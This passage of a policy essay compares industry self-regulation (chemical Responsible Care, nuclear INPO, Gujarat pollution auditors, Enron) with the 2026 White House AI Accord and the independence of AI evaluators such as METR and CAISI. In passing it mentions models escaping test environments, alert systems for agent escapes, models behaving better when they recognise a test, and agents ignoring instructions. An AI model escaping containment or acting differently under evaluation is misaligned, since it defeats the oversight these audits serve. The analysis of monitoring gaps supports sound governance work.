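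An AI audit could have the same weakness. An auditor might correctly certify that a developer has a safety framework, a committee and a procedure for escalating concerns, even if the developer's models are no safer than those of a rival with none of these.

### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter appointed, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

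The process starts with an inspection. INPO monitors operating data from all its members' plants and periodically sends a team to each one. The teams include engineers from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room from their own experience. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

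INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, according to its testimony to the US Senate. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the utilities' chief executives meet in a closed session once a year and see the plants ranked from best to worst. A chief executive whose plant is near the bottom has to sit among people who understand the grade and whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident.

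A bad grade also costs money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that INPO's inspections inform the premiums charged by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' own insurer. He also describes a case in which INPO helped force out the executives of a company that owned a plant. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in insurance as a remedy.

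If a utility still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the regulator. King and Lenox write that it had twice shown its assessment to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant itself, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO grades every plant in the country, and it may have needed so few referrals because every utility knew that the NRC could close its plant.

### How good is the evidence for INPO?

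The classic account is Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title describes companies that one bad operator could ruin. Rees used well over 100 interviews to argue that INPO had transformed nuclear safety, which he found had been in an appalling state before Three Mile Island. Camacho cites some quantitative support, 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

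INPO's effect is much harder to separate from everything else that changed after 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against nuclear plants, and stresses the additional regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. INPO's leaders, by contrast, told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but nobody can do that for INPO because all the utilities joined. The case for INPO therefore rests on interviews and industry-wide trends. It is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care.

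The secrecy of the ratings makes this worse, because people who live near a plant can't find out that it received a 4, and researchers can't check whether plants with bad grades improved. James Ellis, then INPO's president, listed confidentiality among the things that hold members to account, alongside blunt language and insurance rates. A reasonable argument for confidentiality is that plant staff will admit more to a visiting engineer if their admissions don't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

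INPO keeps its findings from the public, but the other chief executives see the ranking, the insurer uses the inspections, and INPO can inform the regulator. The people best able to punish a utility can therefore learn of its failings. When an AI evaluator reports confidentially and only to the developer that hired it, nobody who sees the report has both the power and a reason to penalize the developer.

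### The conditions that differed

King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful schemes all use pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline members, check compliance impartially, and provide a forum for changing the rules. The table compares the chemical and nuclear schemes on four conditions.

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO in its early years |
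|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident harms all | Yes | Yes |
| Firms compete for customers | Yes | Hardly |
| Members can be punished | Only by expulsion, which the association never used | By ranking, dearer insurance and referral to the regulator |
| A regulator stands behind the scheme | No agency enforced the code | The NRC could shut a plant |

**Shared harm.** Both industries met this condition, so it can't explain why their results differed. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by trying to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of all AI developers, which seems likely if governments respond by restricting all of them. But AI developers' fortunes are less closely linked than those of nuclear utilities. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stalled plans for new reactors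 in the United States. After an accident with one company's AI model, many customers could switch to a rival's, which might leave the rival better off.

The comparison between AI and nuclear power is weakest on competition. In INPO's early years, a typical American utility had a monopoly in its area, and state officials set its prices. It lost money if it closed a reactor for repairs, but neighboring utilities couldn't take its customers. Utilities therefore mostly avoided the loss that a firm in the two-firm example suffered when it alone kept its promise. Many nuclear plants have since had to sell their power in competitive markets, and their owners have stayed in INPO, so an established scheme can survive some competition. Nobody knows whether the utilities could have created INPO under the competitive pressure that AI developers face.

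Competition also affects who can inspect. A utility could let a neighbouring utility's engineers into its control room without revealing much of commercial value. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI would see training methods and release plans that are worth a great deal to Google. AI developers therefore need evaluators from outside the industry, but those evaluators are less likely to have run such systems themselves.

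Safety was also profitable more often for nuclear utilities than it is for AI developers. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so preventing one saves a utility money. Some AI safety work is profitable too, because customers want models that follow instructions, but delaying a finished model by two months usually isn't.

INPO now deals with companies that are more like AI developers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, many of them Silicon Valley start-ups, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such firms are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly contribute to that. There are also more innocent explanations. INPO was built around large conventional reactors, many of the new designs exist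 only on paper, and several of the companies said they might join later. Still, the utilities joined after an accident had frightened them all, and most of the newcomers have never built a reactor.

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO's ranking, and antitrust law could make it risky for them to punish one another. Insurers might do some of the punishing instead. Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that would cover a few large companies against catastrophes. He thinks this is unlikely unless governments require it. He also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer would also have to price accidents that have never happened.

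After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted the body "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". He meant it to add to strong federal regulation. No federal regulator licenses American AI developers' models as the NRC licenses reactors. Some law does back the developers' promises, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

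Writers on AI disagree about how far self-regulation can go without a regulator's backing. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* uses aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry schemes can be valuable, because the companies have the expertise and the money. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation the weakest of four ways to govern AI models in use, because several of the technical checks it considers mean little without an independent verifier. That rating depends partly on the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry schemes with independent auditors. INPO would be hard to classify under that definition, because its inspectors come from the industry but a regulator backs them.

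Even a strong regulator can fail to check that companies have done what they claim. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the campaign group POGO, criticizes the NRC for not verifying 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators said they had made. A successful industry scheme can add to this problem by making the regulator seem less necessary. In 2026 the NRC was planning fewer inspections of power plants, and Nieh justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC reduces its oversight too far, INPO will lose much of the threat of regulatory action that made its members listen to it.

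## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave American AI developers a joint scheme of their own. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the new term.) The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

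Like the chemical and nuclear schemes, the Accord followed accidents, though far smaller ones. Infosecurity Magazine connects its wording to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models reached beyond their test environments. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter rules on AI. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and she describes the Accord as an attempt to address public concern without new regulation.

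### The four layers

The text fits on one page and has 308 words, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on an opinion blog. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. The signatories state their belief that each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
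2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

Suppose a company's internal controls include software that alerts staff whenever an AI agent under test reaches the open internet. The internal team stages a harmless escape to see whether the alert goes off, and the outside evaluator repeats the exercise using its own methods. Both report to the board committee. If an alert took nine hours to reach anyone, the committee asks the managers why.

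But if the company had designed the system to send alerts within twelve hours, an alert after nine hours meant the control worked as intended. An agent can do a lot of damage in nine hours, and the Accord doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge whether twelve was a sensible limit. Responsible Care's certificate had much the same weakness. An AI evaluator could still object to the limit, but the company could reply that the question was outside the assessment.

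The Accord also contains no danger threshold and no promise to delay a model. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out that the Accord does not mention slowing down. Judging by the pledges of 2023 to 2025, these omissions make the companies more likely to keep their word, because promises to test have lasted better than promises to stop. They also allow a company to comply without giving up much.

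### What the text leaves open

Some of the vagueness is normal for a one-page document that six competitors had to agree on. The table shows how little it specifies about the outside assessment.

| Question | What the Accord provides |
|---|---|
| What makes an evaluator independent? | No definition, and no rule on conflicts of interest |
| Who chooses and pays? | Each company is to "partner" with an evaluator; the text does not mention payment |
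| What standard applies? | Whether controls work as intended, with common standards left to later meetings |
| By when? | No date |
| Who sees the findings? | The board committee, with no duty to publish |
| What follows a failed assessment? | The company must fix the problem, with no time limit and no duty to hold back a model |
| What if a company ignores the Accord? | No penalty and no supervising agency |

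The six companies do not have to use the same evaluator or tests. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Nautilus reports that Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, said the terms "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are also undefined.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a way for a developer to exploit these gaps, which nothing in the Accord rules out. The developer hires a firm to evaluate its controls, and they agree on a narrow scope that may leave out the main risks. The firm, which may have helped design the controls, writes a favourable report, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system.

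The article discloses that Desai has a commercial interest in the matter. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, formal accreditation. Schellman already sells accredited AI assessments, so rules like these could bring it customers and might keep out small research groups that know more about frontier models. She concedes that experience of auditing a company's controls doesn't qualify someone to judge every aspect of an AI system. Her interest is a reason to be cautious about the remedy she proposes, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the page.

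In terms of the two-firm example, the Accord may raise the chance that an evaluator finds a breach, at least in companies that had little outside testing before. It does not raise the chance that the evaluator can publish what it finds, because the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. That committee could act as a check if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive, but directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may prefer an early release.

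### Is the promise worth having?

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant step because the leaders of "every major American lab" had signed it. The quoted claim is nearly true, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign the Accord. xAI did, although it was not part of the 2023 commitments and failed the Future of Life Institute's index in July. Broad membership matters because a company is more willing to accept a burden that its closest rivals have also accepted.

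The President's signature may matter as much as the companies'. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate AI models, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "hoax". By signing, he accepted that outsiders should examine these companies. The blogger thezvi, who writes mostly about AI risk, counted this as "nonzero Actual Progress" in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*.

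The Accord's closing lines say that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law. Supporters of such a law can quote this to any signatory that later opposes it, though the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the wording does not support legislating now.

A company that breaks a public promise could face a legal sanction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice and act against it, Aalok Mehta explains in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used to work on AI policy at Google. He adds that companies have their own reasons to comply, since people will use AI more if they trust its makers, and that many people inside the companies are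 sincerely worried.

The strength of a deception case would depend on what the companies promised. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applied the same test to the Accord and concluded that it fell short. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and no one can prove a company wrong about what it believes. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly.

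Martin is right about the verbs, but the last sentence of the Accord is firmer than his comparison suggests. In it, the signatories declare that each company is "committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The FTC might build a case on that sentence against a company that hired no evaluator, but it would have a much harder time with a company that hired a weak one.

Martin also objects that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentive to race ahead. He expects no pledge to slow them until safety failures cost them more than they earn by racing. The two-firm example gives the same result when the expected penalty is small. Nautilus reports that Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, was similarly unimpressed that companies may define safety on their own terms.

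David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied to such complaints that existing security laws would punish companies for negligence. Safety advocates answered that these laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Laws that apply afterward can still deter negligence, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has some reason to prevent it, but that reason is weak if the harm would exceed what the company could pay.

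The blog AI Central instead argues that the four layers match what large developers already have, so a law modelled on the Accord would require little new from them while burdening smaller competitors and developers who publish their model weights. This is a fair warning about a future law but a weaker objection to the Accord itself, which binds only its signatories. The blog's claim that every signatory already had all four layers also fits poorly with what the companies agreed to do in December.

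### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group and leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Department of War chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Crowell & Moring adds that the group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

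Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, and overseeing the Accord is at most part of that task. Ferguson's position is especially awkward because he heads the agency that could punish a company for breaking its promise, while also helping to lead a group meant to keep those companies ahead. The two roles needn't conflict in every case. His agency had already opened an inquiry into several AI companies before Trump appointed him.

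On 3 December the group met representatives of the six signatories. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, links the meeting to the Super Intelligence Force, but the White House's statement mentions only an AI task force. The two sides agreed on the dates below, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
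|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates improve on the Accord because an outsider can check at least some of them. For example, an outsider can check whether a company has an external auditor by New Year's Day, which would also make a deception case easier to bring. The word "hire" more or less means that the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who monitors "model safety" has a wider task than one who checks whether controls work as intended, if the companies take the phrase seriously.

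Companies are to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for the controls are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no settled standards to audit against. The standards are also "internal", so it is unclear whether all six companies will share them. If each writes its own, the company with the weakest standards could have the easiest audit.

The same dates apply to all six companies. CNA's account of the statement does not show which of them had already done any of this, but the next table shows that their starting points were very different.

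| Signatory | Outside examination already in place or agreed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR works inside the company; government testing agreement since 2024 |
| OpenAI | Four outside assessors; government testing agreement since 2024 |
| Google | METR examined the risks from its internal agents in early 2026; government testing agreement since May 2026 |
| Meta | METR examined the risks from its internal agents in early 2026 |
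| xAI | Government testing agreement since May 2026 |
| Nvidia | Not established |

The Accord deserves little credit for these arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit independent evaluators before they signed it, and the other arrangements in the table predate it by months. An empty entry is weak evidence that a company has no auditor, since a company can hire one under the Accord without announcing it. Nvidia differs from the other signatories because its main business is selling chips to AI developers, including those signatories, while the Accord's controls apply to models.

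The companies have also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, judge that the Accord otherwise adds little to existing commitments. They think these meetings may be its most important part because of antitrust law. Competitors who agree to delay products risk a lawsuit. An invitation from the White House may make such talks less risky, but a voluntary document can't exempt anyone from the law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies may therefore discuss subjects such as test methods and avoid the harder question of when to hold back a model.

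### Testing by the US government

Companies can also let the government test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the companies to reduce risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest improvements. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* points out that these agreements went further than the Biden administration's earlier voluntary commitments because officials could now examine the models themselves.

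The Trump administration replaced the institute with CAISI and in May 2026 extended the testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Neither announcement included Meta or Nvidia, so only four of the Accord's six signatories had agreed to government testing in this way.

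In June the President ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring think he was reacting to the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. By August officials had a framework for these examinations and had gone through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how hard the tests are, or whether a company that declines to take part does so because the terms are unreasonable or because it fears the result.

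A government tester is in some ways more independent than a private one. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need the developer's business. A company also risks more by refusing a government, which buys AI systems and can open investigations, than by refusing a nonprofit. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that CAISI embarrasses can withhold its next model or offer less time with it. Officials who want to see that model therefore have a reason to be tactful. METR has disclosed a similar reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

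CAISI also answers to officials with their own interests. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House has told the public that AI companies can police themselves, and that Vice President Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them. If CAISI found shortly before release that a favoured company's model was dangerous, publishing the result would embarrass the administration as well as the company. The same officials might be glad to publish a bad result about a company they disliked.

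Political favour can also change quickly. The administration had a very troubled relationship with Anthropic until Trump had dinner with Amodei in September and then praised him in public. Thezvi expects the relationship to reverse several more times within a year. A reader who sees only some of CAISI's results can't know why officials released those and not others, though none of this shows that CAISI has ever softened or exaggerated a finding.

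Such testing can still make models safer if the developer is willing to fix the faults it finds, even if nobody publishes them. According to The News International, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the Accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders. That would resemble INPO's referrals to the NRC, but the NRC could shut down a reactor, whereas CAISI's voluntary agreements give it no power to stop a model's release.

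## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

The companies that signed the Accord agreed to hire their own auditors by the end of 2026. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had hired their own pollution auditors since 1996, but the state's environmental regulator thought so little of the reports that it worked with four economists to test a different system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which is probably the best evidence on whether auditors report differently when the companies they examine no longer choose and pay them.

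### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court ordered environmental audits of factories because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

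Audit prices were so low that many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

The researchers studied all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. A random draw put 233 of them in a treatment group, and the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The treatment changed four things:

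1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

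Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of factories that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Where factories chose their auditors, the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors falsely reported a reading as within the limit in 29 per cent of cases. They presumably chose readings just below the limit because very low ones might have made the regulator suspicious.

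Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution from factories in the treatment group was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

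In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the difference between the groups remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The same firm was more truthful about a factory that couldn't dismiss it than about one that could, so the treatment didn't simply attract more honest auditors. This matters for AI because developers often defend their choice of evaluator by pointing to its reputation. A good reputation is worth something, but in Gujarat the terms of the work changed what the same firms reported.

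### What the experiment can and can't credit

Every factory in the treatment group got the assigned auditor, the central payment, the higher fee and the chance of a re-check, so the experiment can't show which of these had the largest effect. Duflo and colleagues present some evidence that the second year's accuracy bonus helped in its own right, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the treatment group got the bonus that year.

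There are good reasons to think the parts depend on one another. An auditor who earned a higher fee but didn't fear re-checks could keep the fee and take a bribe too. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would attract customers even under occasional re-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will cut corners. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so the higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the auditors' honesty.

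The regulator's power also mattered. It followed up its inspections with thousands of actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a factory's electricity. Factories probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on reports it could now believe. In terms of the two-firm example, the treatment raised p, the chance that a breach is discovered, where F, what a firm loses if caught, was already high. An honest report on an AI model might change much less if nobody who reads it can punish the developer.

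Pollution is also easier to re-check than the behaviour of an AI model. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. Two competent, honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing several agents working together.

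Honest auditors can also be fooled. Factories in both groups knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on those days, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries, but they are still strong evidence that a company's power to choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit, and that better terms can correct much of the problem.

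### Company accounts and credit ratings

American accounting had a similar problem, and Congress chose a milder remedy. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

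The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to a company whose accounts it audits. It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. It created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor instead of the company's managers. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change the whole audit firm periodically, but Congress did not require it.

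These rules remove the temptation of consulting fees but not of the audit fee itself. They may still work tolerably well because the oversight board can examine an auditor's work and put the auditor out of business. No such board oversees AI evaluators.

Credit ratings show how the temptation grows with the money at stake. A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings for the same companies from two agencies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the seller-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to charge for their ratings up front. An agency paid in advance needn't worry that a low rating will lose it the current fee, but it may still worry about losing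 future business.

### Conditions of independence for AI evaluators

Seven questions follow from these cases and from the way AI companies work with evaluators:

1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays it, and can the payment depend on the result?
3. What other business does it have with the developer?
4. Who decides what it examines?
5. May the developer's staff speak to it freely?
6. Who controls what it publishes, and when?
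7. Can an unwelcome report cost it the next contract or its access?

The cases of Gujarat, Enron and the rating agencies are mostly about how selection, payment and the fear of losing future work affect auditors. Those auditors had a fairly standard task. In Gujarat, for example, the rules listed the pollutants to measure, and the report routinely went to the regulator. An AI evaluator, by contrast, usually has to negotiate what it will examine and what it may publish.

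A company that controls the questions can limit an evaluation to the kind of narrow scope Desai warned about, making even an honest evaluation misleading. A scrupulous evaluator hired only to test biology may correctly report a low biological risk, even if the same models often ignore instructions when they work as agents inside the company.

Conversations with staff matter because documents rarely record everything. An engineer may know that a monitoring system was off for a week, or that her team dropped a test after the model failed it. She is unlikely to mention either with her manager in the room, and the evaluator may never meet her if the company picks who gets interviewed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for keeping the right to pick interviewees in some of its agreements.

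An unpaid evaluator may still not control what gets published. METR did its early work with GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nobody should consider those models audited. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was also unpaid, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the published summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement, so any edits may well have been harmless, but readers can't check that without seeing what changed.

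The threat of losing access, which METR and CAISI both face, can undermine all the other protections. Even if a neutral body selects an evaluator, a fund pays it, and its contract lets it publish anything that isn't a trade secret, the developer may still be able to end the arrangement at short notice. A well-intentioned evaluator might then soften its report to keep the access it needs to warn people about the next model.

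### Rules proposed in 2025 and 2026

A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, Tom's Guide reports. Congress imposed a similar rule on accountants after Enron. Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, would probably not meet this standard, because the two companies run a joint business group.

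The word "significant" will need a definition. Suppose a consultancy with revenue of $50 billion earns $5 million for evaluating a developer and $200 million from other work with it (the figures are invented). The other work is only 0.4 per cent of its revenue, so the consultancy hardly depends on the developer. But the managers of that work have forty times as much to lose as the evaluation brings in. A sensible rule would therefore compare the other business with the evaluation fee as well as with total revenue. Andersen's conduct is a good reason to ban commercial ties, though the evaluators behind the letter also have an interest in such a ban, because it would keep large consultancies out and leave more of the field to small specialists.

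On 14 October 2026, METR proposed rules under which developers would allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Mother Jones adds that METR's October proposals on evaluating unreleased models would give evaluators roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

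Prompt publication matters more in AI than in most industries because a report on a model that the company has already replaced can't affect a release. Of METR's requests, disclosing the limits on an evaluator's access is the easiest for a developer to grant. If an evaluator writes that it asked for the training records from March and did not get them, readers can tell which of its conclusions to discount, while rivals learn almost nothing useful. These rules would not settle who selects or pays the evaluator.

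Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was between $10 million and $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for evaluators, such as experience and good security, and approve their methods. Evaluators would have to rotate after working with one company for a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

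Of these proposals, the common fund comes closest to the Gujarat treatment, but Koivula and Tlaie do not call for random assignment, surprise re-checks or pay for accuracy, all of which may have mattered in Gujarat. The fund could add re-checks by paying a second evaluator to repeat a sample of each report's tests. Where the science is too immature for repeat tests, the second evaluator could instead judge whether the same evidence supports the report's conclusions.

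In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the central pool, and the factories had no control over it. AI companies would finance their own fund, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a fund would stay independent of them.

### Cost, secrets, scarce skills and capture

The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what factories usually paid, and the re-checks cost extra. Proper evaluation of AI models will be expensive too, but at 0.05 per cent a company would pay $5 for every $10,000 of capital spending. Expense is a weak objection from the largest developers. They lose far more if an evaluation takes up their engineers' time or delays a release, and a common fund doesn't reduce that loss.

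Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, and that both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential material. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger. For example, if a company rewards its model in training for finishing tasks by any means, both its rivals and anyone trying to judge whether the model will break rules would want to know how.

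Some of the proposed protections would weaken independence. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which conflicts with private interviews. Another was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make an evaluator rely more heavily on a single company, which Koivula and Tlaie count among the threats to independence. A waiting period between companies might be a better compromise, provided someone pays the evaluator's staff in the meantime.

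Evaluators can also answer the objection by guarding secrets well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes approved devices, login keys, a list of permitted software, and controls that let researchers see records only from models they have permission to study. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but the incidents show that the companies' concern is reasonable. Cryptographic and hardware methods may eventually help both sides. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores methods that would let an evaluator test a model without seeing its inner workings or revealing the test questions to a developer who could train the model on them.

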